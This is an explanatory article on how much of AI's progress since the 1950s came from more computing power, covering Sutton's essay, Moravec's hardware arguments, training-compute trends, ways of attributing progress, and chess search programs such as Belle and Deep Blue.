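# How much of AI's progress since the 1950s has come from more computing power

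## What is claimed about computing power and AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things for which people use intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or recognising a face. These machines have improved enormously since the field began in the 1950s, and researchers disagree about why. The possible causes are more computing power, or compute (the amount of arithmetic a machine does), better algorithms (the procedures a program follows) and more data to learn from. The best-known argument for compute is a short essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta.

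Sutton (2019) concludes in *The Bitter Lesson* from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". A general method in this sense needs little knowledge of the particular problem and keeps improving as it gets more compute. The alternative is for experts to write their own knowledge into the program, such as a chess player's sense of a good position. Sutton holds that adding such knowledge always helps in the short term but that general methods do better in the long run, and that researchers are slow to accept this because they find it satisfying to build in their own understanding.

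He gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Massive search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, though learning from self-play mattered too. In speech recognition, some entrants to a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American military's research agency, built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, but statistical methods that did much more computation beat them. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed features, and the field has since replaced all of these with networks that have only a few built-in assumptions about images.

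Sutton attributes the pattern to the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. This trend generalises Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Suppose the cost halves every two years. Over a two-year project, the amount of compute a researcher's budget can buy only doubles, so the quickest way to get a better result is to build in some expertise. After ten years the same budget buys 32 times as much compute, and after twenty about a thousand times as much. By then, a method that can use the extra compute has overtaken one that can't. Built-in knowledge may also get in the way, because it complicates a program and makes general methods harder to apply.

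According to Sutton, two kinds of method, search and learning, seem able to use unlimited computing power. Search means generating possibilities and checking where they lead. A chess program, for example, tries a move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, and a faster machine looks further ahead. Learning means the program adjusts itself using examples or its own play.

The idea is older than the essay. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the human optic nerve with the computers then at Stanford. He found the machines short by a factor of more than a million, according to the AI researcher Samuel Albanie in *Reflections on 2025*. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, written the same year and kept in a file under the initials JMC (those of John McCarthy, a founder of the field), objects that current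 ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. The writer also thought that existing computers could do it if somebody programmed them well enough.

### Compute, training and loss

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates that training a leading AI model today takes around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. ENIAC, the American general-purpose computer of 1946, performed about 500 FLOP per second. At that speed, training the model would take about six million billion years.

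Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which use long sequences of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. A network's adjustable numbers are called its parameters. During training, the network makes a prediction for an example, and a program compares it with the right answer and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up AI*, the number of examples has grown from 40 for Theseus, Claude Shannon's maze-solving mechanical mouse of 1950, to trillions for the largest modern systems. For a language model, the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

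Language models are usually scored by their loss, the average error of their predictions on text they have not seen, so a lower loss is better. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39. If the probability is always one in two, the loss is about 0.69.

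Model size, data and compute hang together through a rule of thumb that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, also use:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with a billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP for OpenAI's language model GPT-2, 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> for GPT-3 and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4, so each took roughly 70 times as much compute as the one before.

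All these figures are for training. Each use of a model also takes compute, and the split between training and use depends on the method. A chess program that examines more positions before it moves uses more compute during play, whereas a network that learns from more text uses more during training.

### Three different claims

People often cite Sutton's essay for more than its thesis. For example, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes Sutton and Moravec to support the statement that compute, data and algorithmic efficiency have together driven AI's long-run improvement. That statement is about inputs, while Sutton's thesis is about which methods work best. His thesis is also distinct from two stronger-sounding claims about compute.

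- **The general-methods claim** is Sutton's own: methods that can absorb more compute beat methods built on human knowledge in the long run.
- **The largest-share claim** is that more compute accounts for more of AI's measured progress than any other input does. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* makes it for one field, estimating that about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models came from larger scale.
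- **The only-driver claim** is that compute is the one input that has produced progress consistently, in every period and every field. MIT FutureTech come near it when they describe hardware efficiency as the binding constraint of the last 70 years, with algorithms and data "downstream of compute". Sutton leans the same way in one sentence, where he calls the leveraging of computation "the only thing that matters in the long run".

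An invented example shows how far these claims can diverge. In a field that identifies birds from recordings, ornithologists write programs that compare a recording with their descriptions of songs, while a competing group builds programs that learn from labelled recordings. The table gives two possible histories of this field over three decades, with better software expressed as the growth in compute that would have brought the same improvement.

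| | Growth in compute, by decade | Gain from software, by decade | Best program at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady computers | 10×, 10×, 10× | none, 10,000×, none | the one that learns |
| Steady software | 1,000×, none, 1,000× | 10×, 10×, 10× | the ornithologists' |

In the case where computers improved steadily, the general-methods claim is true. The only-driver claim is also true, because compute was the only factor that brought progress in all three decades. The largest-share claim is false, because software contributed a factor of 10,000 and compute only 1,000. Where software improved steadily instead, the largest-share claim is true, because compute contributed a factor of a million and software a thousand. The only-driver claim is false, because the programs went on improving in the middle decade, when compute contributed nothing. The general-methods claim is also false, because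 the ornithologists used the extra arithmetic to check more descriptions and stayed ahead.

### Swapping old parts for new

Evidence for the general-methods claim has to come from comparing methods over long periods. The claim is hard to test because of the word "ultimately", which, as the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out in his notes on Sutton's essay, could mean five years or a hundred. An expert-built system that leads for a decade does not refute the claim, but the claim would be much harder to defend if such systems still led in a field where compute had grown many thousandfold.

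The largest-share claim can be tested more directly by exchanging parts between old and new systems. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this with programs for SAT, a classic logic problem. A SAT solver takes a formula made of statements that may be true or false, and either finds a combination of true and false values that makes the whole formula true or shows that none exists. They ran old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. For each combination of old or new solvers and old or new computer, the best solver solved the following number of problems out of 200.

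| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 73 | 93 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 106 | 195 |

Fichte and colleagues found that new software on the old machine narrowly beat old software on the new machine, and concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports a similar comparison in chess, in which a modern program was still very strong with 1997 computing power.

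This kind of test requires old software that has survived and still runs, and Fichte and colleagues compare the hunt for it to "digging through a burnt library". They left out solvers that use many processors at once, because the old machine had nothing comparable, so the test probably understates what modern hardware can do. They warn that other problems or solvers might give a different result.

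The new computer alone adds 20 problems to the original 73, and the new software alone adds 33, but together they add 122 (see the bottom right corner of the table). More than half of the improvement therefore needs both, and the experiment doesn't show how to divide that part between them.

### What a "share" means when inputs multiply

The share of progress credited to compute can depend on the order in which the gains are counted. If a laboratory gets 10 times the compute and also finds an algorithm that is 10 times as efficient, the two together are worth 100 times the original compute, a gain of 99 units on a starting point of 1. If the compute is counted first, it takes the total from 1 to 10 and accounts for 9 of the 99 units, or 9 percent. If it is counted second, it takes the total from 10 to 100 and accounts for 90 units, or 91 percent.

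One remedy is to average each input's contribution over every possible order, a method from game theory whose results are called Shapley values. In the example of 10 times 10, this gives each input half of the improvement. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied the method to image-recognition programs. They fitted a formula that predicts a program's accuracy from its year, data and compute, changed these inputs from old values to new ones in all six orders, and averaged the improvement from each input.

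Another remedy is to count in powers of ten. Compute and efficiency each contribute one power, again half each, and the order no longer matters. But the two remedies agree here only because the factors are equal. If compute grows a thousandfold and efficiency tenfold, compute's share is 75 percent in powers of ten but only 55 percent by averaging the plain gains. The share also depends on what is measured, as Ho and colleagues' work on language models shows. By their rough extrapolation, compute grew about a millionfold from 2014 to 2023 and better algorithms added the equivalent of a further 22,000-fold increase, which gives compute 58 percent in powers of ten. When they instead averaged the improvement in the models' predictions, compute scaling accounted for between 60 and 95 percent.

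The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), saw a more fundamental problem than the choice of scale. He wrote that if two men lay bricks, one can count the bricks each has laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare their contributions by volume. Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability* makes the same point with rectangles. The area of a single rectangle can't be attributed more to its length than to its width, though differences in area among a group of rectangles may come mostly from their lengths.

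Statisticians usually fall back on that last kind of question, about differences. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), for instance, divides the variation in 793 language models' scores on a test called MMLU-Pro among scale, progress that all developers share, and factors particular to each company. Lewontin's objection is that such an answer applies only to the sample studied, because it depends on how much each input happened to vary there. If all 793 models had used the same compute, compute would explain none of the variation, however much it mattered to every one of them. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures similarly depend on which models are compared. They attribute to algorithms 71 percent of the improvement from AlexNet, the 2012 image program that made neural networks popular, to the later ResNeXt-101, but 25 percent of the improvement from ResNeXt-101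 to BiT-L. Even if compute accounts for a large share of past progress, that share doesn't show how much the next tenfold increase in compute will improve performance.

Some estimates avoid the averaging by measuring one input's contribution and crediting the other with the rest. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that Katja Grace did this for chess and Go in 2013, estimating how much a doubling of hardware improved performance and crediting software with the remainder. Across several fields, she put the gains from algorithms at roughly 50 to 100 percent of those from hardware, and suggested treating the figures as optimistic. The method's weakness is that it credits any improvement that needs both inputs to the one calculated last.

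Computing power also contributes to algorithmic progress. Faster machines let researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms sooner, as *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) notes. Some algorithms also help more at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two such innovations, a new network design called the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, could account for most of the algorithmic progress in language models between 2017 and 2023. The estimate relies on extrapolation, but if it is right, much of the progress that other studies credit to algorithms would not have happened without the growth in computing power.

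### Checking period by period

The claim that computing power is the only driver of AI progress can be tested without percentages. It is false if AI ever advanced while compute stood still, or if compute ever grew while AI did not advance. The three decades from about 1960 to 1990 are an obvious period to check. According to Moravec, as summarised by Albanie, the typical AI researcher had a machine that ran around one million instructions per second throughout that period, because the number of researchers grew and funding kept their individual machines small.

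Memories of more recent periods also conflict with the claim that compute is the only driver of progress. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled in a comment reposted by Simon Willison (2024) that the field lacked ideas around 2011 and that he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, whereas by 2024 he knew exactly what he would do with one. MIT FutureTech responds to this sort of evidence by arguing that many of the essential ideas dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and that with more compute researchers would have seen earlier which of them worked and found the missing ones sooner. That may well be true, but crediting compute with every algorithm it helped people find makes the claim very hard to refute, since any advance in a period of flat compute can then count as a late effect of earlier machines.

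The test also depends on whose computing power one counts. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, wrote that AI's performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. In the published exchange that followed (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked which researchers he meant. Hanson observed that if the median researcher's machine sets the pace, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everybody else. He suggested, as an alternative, that the largest machine available to any AI researcher sets the pace.

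## Where AI's computing power came from, from the 1950s to 2026

To find the compute in a training run, multiply the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the length of the run in seconds and the share of the chips' rated speed that the program achieves. In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as *AI and Compute*, one worked example is AlexNet. That network trained for between five and six days on two graphics chips, each rated at 1.58 trillion FLOP per second, and OpenAI assumed that it achieved a third of that speed:

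2 chips × 1.58 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP

Counting the operations directly, from the size of the network and the number of images it processed, gives almost the same answer. By OpenAI's figures, a later image network called Xception trained for 30 days on 60 chips. That was 30 times as many chips, each 5.4 times as fast, running for 5.5 times as long, so the total computation rose roughly 900-fold. Counted in powers of ten, faster chips supplied only a quarter of the increase.

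Epoch AI found a similar pattern among leading models since 2018. Each year the chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. These figures multiply to about 3.6, a little less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because the records of some models lack one of the figures. At this rate, chip speed doubles every two years, which is the traditional pace of Moore's law. The rest of the growth came from buying more chips and running them for longer.

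The same growth can also be divided between higher spending and lower prices. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If compute grew 4.2-fold a year, a dollar bought about 1.7 times as much of it each year, and higher spending accounts for about three-fifths of the growth in powers of ten. This split is rough, since the uncertainty in the cost estimate alone means that compute per dollar could have grown anywhere from 1.3-fold to 2.1-fold a year. Even so, the falling cost of computation, which is Sutton's explanation for the success of general methods, probably accounts for less than half of the recent growth, with higher spending by developers accounting for the rest.

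### Training compute since 1952

The longest series is in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), for which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to learn, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable, for instance by having more than 1,000 citations. They estimated compute by OpenAI's two methods, counting operations where they could and otherwise working from chips and training time. For the second method, they often assumed that a program achieved 10 percent of its chips' rated speed, whereas OpenAI usually assumed 33 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). They counted only the final training run, because developers rarely report how much compute went into the experiments before it.

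The table compares their results with OpenAI's and with the current rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

| Source | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 milestones | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 of ordinary scale | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 of very large scale | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
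| OpenAI | about 15 well-known results | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 10× |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | the most compute-intensive | recent years | about 5 months | about 5× |

Before 2010, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law. After that it grew much faster, though Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden jump when the growth rate changed. Starting with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, some very large systems used about a hundred or more times as much compute as others of their time, presumably because large companies were paying. Sevilla and colleagues are not confident that these systems form a separate trend.

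OpenAI's rate is the best known but the least typical. It is based on a 300,000-fold increase in compute between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. Doubling every two years would have given about a sixfold increase over the same period. But AlphaGo Zero used so much compute for its time that GPT-3, three years later, needed only 1.5 times as much. A study therefore finds very fast growth if it ends with AlphaGo Zero and almost none if it starts there. Epoch AI now leaves AlphaGo Zero out of the trend because most of its compute went into simulating games to produce training data.

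The series starts at around 30,000 FLOP. As of mid-2026, the largest known run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP according to Epoch AI. Grok 4 is a language model from the company xAI. That is an increase of 22 powers of ten, about ten of them in the 58 years before 2010 and twelve in the 15 years after.

### Did AI wait for hardware?

In 1976, long before anyone had collected these figures, Moravec argued that AI was progressing slowly because it lacked computing power. He based his estimate on human vision. The eye takes in about ten images a second, and he estimated that the visual system applies around a thousand simple operations, such as detecting edges, to each one. A PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation on an image of a million points, so matching the visual system would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He compared AI researchers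 to people trying to design the perfect aircraft without a strong engine, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly". He thought that because they were short of computing power, they were looking for methods that needed less of it, which might not exist.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* conceded that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power, but argued that if brute force could solve vision, somebody should have been able to demonstrate it on one picture. By Moravec's figures, an existing machine could fully process an image in 160,000 seconds, and a newer model in 32,000, or about nine hours. The objection is good if the program already exists, but a program that learns has to process many pictures first. AlexNet's training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, which would take more than 100,000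 years at nine hours an image.

Moravec's timing was poor. In 1976 he expected a million dollars to buy the computing power of a human brain within ten years, but by 1998 he had moved the date to the 2020s. He had also raised his estimate of the power required. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls calculating in the 1970s that it would take a trillion operations per second. By 1998 his estimate was a hundred times higher.

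Moravec wrote in 1998 that AI researchers' machines stayed at about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from 1960 to 1990, while general computing power grew 100,000-fold. In the 1960s, a laboratory paid a few million dollars for a good fraction of 1 MIPS. A 1 MIPS machine cost $100,000 as a VAX in the early 1980s, $10,000 as a Sun-3 workstation a few years later, and $1,000 as a cheap personal computer in 1990. As prices fell, researchers bought more and cheaper machines, but not faster ones. The typical machine then sped up to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

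The record of learning systems seems to contradict Moravec, but it is not conclusive. The trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted implies that training compute grew about 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, as fast as computing in general. OpenAI later extended its own series back to 1959 and found that AI's lean periods had little effect on training compute. However, both series consist of outstanding systems, and Moravec was describing ordinary ones. Training compute can also grow without faster machines if training runs for longer. A 1-MIPS computer carries out a million instructions in a second and 2.6 trillion in a month. Finally, Sevilla and colleagues fitted a single line to 19 systems over 58 years, which cannot show whether growth paused in the middle.

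Moravec's figures also leave out one improvement. In the 1970s many people shared each laboratory computer, and he estimated at the time that sharing left each user about a tenth of its power. A researcher who moved to a personal workstation of the same speed therefore had perhaps ten times as much computing power, though this gain is far smaller than 100,000-fold.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) raised the question of the largest machines by mentioning the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors that some AI laboratories owned before 1990. Moravec replied that hardly anybody in those laboratories used it. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on one with 4,096 processors, but because the processors were slow to exchange data, he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS for his desktop computer.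 Most true supercomputers belonged to nuclear weapons laboratories and code-breakers. Chess was the main public exception, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity.

From about 1960 to 1990, most AI programs did not use increasing amounts of computing power. For ordinary laboratories, the evidence is the account of somebody who worked in one. Chess programs were an exception, and some learning systems probably were too. The field as a whole did have more computers, which let more people try more ideas. But anyone who credits 70 years of AI progress to cheaper computing has to account for the three decades in which most programs did not use more of it.

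Whether these years support the claim that compute is the only consistent driver depends on how much AI improved during them. Moravec thought it barely improved, which would count in compute's favour. He also pointed to progress in reading printed text as machines got faster. The good programs that appeared at around 10 MIPS relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and at 100 MIPS programs arrived that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Hanson objected that many researchers had deliberately avoided such fields and chosen problems that they thought were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, faster computers would not have helped them much. Moravec answered that they had made "a giant mistake", because most human intelligence is unconscious and takes enormous amounts of both computation and knowledge. This partly supports Hanson's point, since faster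 machines do not by themselves supply the knowledge.

### Why graphics chips changed the supply

The Connection Machine was one of several attempts to build cheap, specialised supercomputers for AI. According to Moravec, such machines usually took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less. Graphics chips avoided this problem because people who played video games bought them in large numbers, which paid for each new generation regardless of demand from AI researchers.

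An ordinary processor carries out a few sequences of instructions very quickly. A graphics chip has many simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at once, since a game must calculate the colour of every point on the screen many times a second. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and a large share of them don't depend on one another's results, so the same chip can do many of them at the same time. Each of the two cards that trained AlexNet had a rated speed of more than a trillion operations per second. In 1998, according to Moravec, machines that could do a few trillion instructions per second cost tens of millions of dollars. (Instructions and rated FLOP are not quite comparable, but the difference in price is far larger than any such discrepancy.)

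Researchers used graphics chips for machine learning before AlexNet made the approach famous. Sevilla and colleagues trace the idea of using them for large-scale machine learning to 2005. Researchers were training image networks on them by 2006, and the practice was common for large models by 2010.

OpenAI reports that most leading results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, because few groups had the infrastructure for more. From 2014 to 2016, the largest training runs used 10 to 100 chips, and adding more brought diminishing returns. Faster connections between chips, chips designed for AI, and training methods that divided the work better then raised that limit. Some of the growth in compute therefore depended on better algorithms, which makes it harder to separate their contributions to AI's progress.

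### What limits further growth

The length of training runs is the factor closest to its limit. A developer who waits can use better chips and methods, so a very long run may finish behind a shorter one that started later. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months and expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and other trends continued, growth in training compute would slow from 4.2-fold a year to about 2.7-fold. Developers could offset this by adding chips faster.

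The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A company can grow its computing power faster than the supply by taking a bigger share of it, but not indefinitely. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so taking all the rest would increase their compute three- to fivefold, and only once. A new chip plant takes three to five years to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless cites an estimate that chip production could support a run with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, ten times what the present trend requires.

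The same source forecasts that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, enough for millions of American homes. OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre would reach 1.2 gigawatts. By connecting data centres in different regions, the United States could probably supply about 10 gigawatts for a single run, enough for the lower half of that range.

Whether anyone will pay is less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute for a leading training run costs about $500 million, and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. At the growth rate that Cottier and colleagues found, the cost would rise from $500 million in 2026 to about $17 billion in 2030. Spending has kept up so far. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433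 million in all of 2023. Those totals include the cost of serving customers, so they depend on revenue as well as on investors' willingness to keep funding the company.

If power and money stop growing, only efficiency is left. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, starts from a simple identity:

compute = power × time × efficiency

Efficiency here is the number of operations per unit of energy. Better chips, less precise arithmetic, leaner network designs or better software can improve it. Lu argues that efficiency has to keep doubling because each improvement in a model takes much more compute than the last. With the exponent Lu uses, halving the part of a model's loss that compute can remove takes about 60,000 times as much compute, or 16 doublings.

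This account overstates the role of efficiency in recent growth, because most of the growth since 2018 came from using more chips for longer. It becomes more convincing as the number of chips and the running time approach their limits. If power and running time were fixed, all 16 doublings would have to come from efficiency, which would take 32 years at the traditional Moore's law pace of one doubling every two years.

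## Search in chess and Go

Chess programmers could borrow some of the fastest computers in the world during the decades when most AI researchers' machines were not getting faster. They could also measure precisely how well their programs played, so chess is one of the best fields for studying the effect of extra computing power. Sutton counts both chess and Go as victories for massive search. Faster search steadily improved chess programs for decades, but it achieved little in Go until researchers found a better way to judge positions.

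### How a program looks ahead

The moves and replies that a chess program considers form a tree of possible positions. A program that followed every line to the end of the game would play perfectly, but there are too many lines for any computer to do this. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) credits the usual compromise to Claude Shannon, who proposed in 1949 that the program stop after a limited number of plies (moves by one player) and estimate who is winning. The formula for this estimate is called the evaluation function. A simple one adds up the pieces on each side, counting a pawn as one and a queen as nine, and better ones also consider factors such as king safety.

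The program then works backwards from these estimates using a rule called minimax. It assumes that it will choose the move with the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent will choose the move with the lowest, since what is bad for the program is good for the opponent. Suppose the program has two possible moves, and the opponent can answer the first in two ways, with scores of +3 and −1. The opponent would choose −1, so the first move is worth −1. If the first reply the program examines to its second move has a score of −4, the second move is worth −4 at most. The program can reject it without examining the other replies, because it is already worse than the first move.

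Skipping replies in this way is alpha-beta pruning. It never makes the program choose a worse move. To reject a bad move, the program needs only one good reply to it, though it must check all of its own answers to that reply. In about half of the plies, it can therefore look at one move instead of all of them. If every position has b legal moves and the search goes d plies deep (with d even), the number of final positions is:

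plain minimax: b<sup>d</sup>

alpha-beta at its best: 2b<sup>d/2</sup> − 1

With 35 legal moves per position, a typical number in chess, a four-ply search examines about 1.5 million final positions without pruning and as few as 2,449 with alpha-beta pruning. To reach that minimum, the program must try the strongest move first every time. If it always tries the weakest first, alpha-beta saves nothing.

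With alpha-beta, each extra ply multiplies the compute required by an average of √b in the best case, instead of b. A thousand times the compute then allows a search log 1,000 / log √b plies deeper.

| | Legal moves | Cost of an extra ply with alpha-beta | Extra plies from 1,000× compute, plain minimax | Extra plies from 1,000× compute, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 35 | 5.9× | 1.9 | 3.9 |
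| Go | about 250 | 15.8× | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Alpha-beta is an early example of a scale-dependent improvement, an algorithm that helps more when more compute is available. It reduces the number of positions a program must examine by a factor very roughly equal to the number it still examines. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, examined close to 40 billion positions per move, and Hsu, who designed its chips, estimates that alpha-beta reduced the search by a factor of up to 40 billion. With plain minimax, the same hardware would have searched only about half as deep.

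Another idea from the same period, quiescence search, deals with positions in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after a queen takes a pawn, the evaluation function counts the captured pawn but not the queen the opponent is about to take. The program therefore keeps following captures past its normal limit until the exchange is over. According to Hsu, an early measurement found that a program with this feature matched one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search multiplies the number of positions by two to four, while four more plies multiply it by up to a thousand, so the idea was equivalent to something like a 250- to 500-fold increase in computing power.

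### Belle's matches against itself

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. The gap between two ratings gives the score that the stronger player should expect, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−gap/400</sup>)

A gap of 100 points gives 64 percent and a gap of 200 gives 76 percent.

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built a chess machine called Belle, with special circuits for generating moves and evaluating positions. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* gives its price as $17,000 and its speed as 160,000 positions per second. To measure how much searching deeper improved play, Thompson had Belle play against copies of itself that differed only in the number of plies they searched, so only computing power could explain the result.

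*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results of trials in which chess programs played against versions of themselves. In 1982 Thompson ran 100 games between versions whose search depths differed by one ply, at depths of three to eight plies, and each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average. A second trial with Condon, of 300 games at four to nine plies, found an average gain of 217 points per ply. If each extra ply takes six times the compute, these gains come to roughly 85 to 95 points per doubling of compute. Other researchers repeated the experiment with the programs Hitech, Lotech, Phoenix and The Turk, and found gains of about 195 to 232 points per ply.

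These trials established that more search helps, but most had only 16 to 20 games per match, too few to show whether the gain shrinks as the search gets deeper. By the formula Heinz uses, a 75 percent score over 20 games is compatible with a true advantage of about 40 to 480 points. Heinz estimated that a test for diminishing returns needs at least 1,000 games per match, and ran 17,150 games with the commercial program Fritz 6 at depths of 5 to 12 plies. As both sides searched deeper, the stronger version won less often and drew more. In a later set of 24,000 games, the gain from one more ply fell from 169 points at 6 plies to 84 at 12.

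### Deep Blue's speed and its knowledge

Deep Blue in 1997 had 480 special chess chips controlled by 30 ordinary processors. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, and a general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions for each position. The whole machine sustained about 200 million positions per second, 1,250 times Belle's speed. By the arithmetic above, this speedup should add about four plies, which matches the difference between Belle's search depth of about 8 plies and Deep Blue's of about 12. Deep Blue also followed some forcing lines, in which the opponent has few sensible replies, to a depth of about 40 plies.

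But Deep Blue's designers thought its 1997 win also depended on chess knowledge. An earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996. That match was even after four games, but Kasparov then worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that "computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice", and the team redesigned the chip to hold as much chess knowledge as possible, treating speed as the second priority. They made the weight of each feature in the evaluation function adjustable, and changed some of the weights between games of the 1997 match. More work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge.

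Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list five reasons for the victory: the chips, the parallel design, the search extensions, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmasters' games. The last two contain a great deal of human knowledge. Sutton's account is still right about the broad contest between methods. Early programs tried to imitate how people think about chess, and by the late 1970s fast search was beating them. But the machine that beat the world champion combined fast search with expert knowledge, and by the end its builders thought more knowledge would help more than a faster machine.

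### Compute's share of progress in chess and Go

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) is the most direct attempt to relate computing power to playing strength over the whole history of computer chess and Go. It fits a straight line to Elo rating against the logarithm of computing power. The chess data consist of 31 points on programs from 1957 to 2019, a period in which computing power grew by a factor of about 100 million. The Go data consist of 104 points, mostly from 1990 on because few earlier developers recorded their hardware.

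| | Elo points per tenfold increase in compute | Variation in Elo that compute explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 | 88 percent |
| Go | 246 | 49 percent |

The slopes are nearly identical, and the one for chess is close to the 200 points per tenfold increase that the Deep Blue team used when they planned their machine. The percentages overstate compute's share of progress, because the line has only one explanatory variable and both hardware and software improved over these decades. If software had added 20 points every year while compute also rose every year, the line would include those points in compute's effect. Thompson and colleagues therefore understate the role of other things, such as better algorithms, when they attribute only the remaining 12 percent in chess to them. Go's lower percentage probably reflects the abrupt changes of method in that game, which a line based on compute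 alone fits badly.

Thompson and colleagues defend their causal language by pointing out that engineers in these fields test whether more computing power helps before they pay for it. They concede that this argument is weaker for chess after 1997, when the cost of the computers fell. Experiments such as Belle's trials show that more computing power helps, but not that it caused 88 percent of the improvement.

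Trials in which the program stays the same provide a better check on the slope. Belle gained roughly 280 to 320 points per tenfold increase in compute, more than the 242 of the historical line. Later, in 2008, the organisers of a Swedish ratings list moved to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average rating rose by 120 points. If that counts as eight times the compute, the gain is about 133 points per tenfold increase, little more than half of what the line implies. Extra compute seems to have raised ratings more when programs were weak than when they were very strong, so software must account for a growing part of the later progress.

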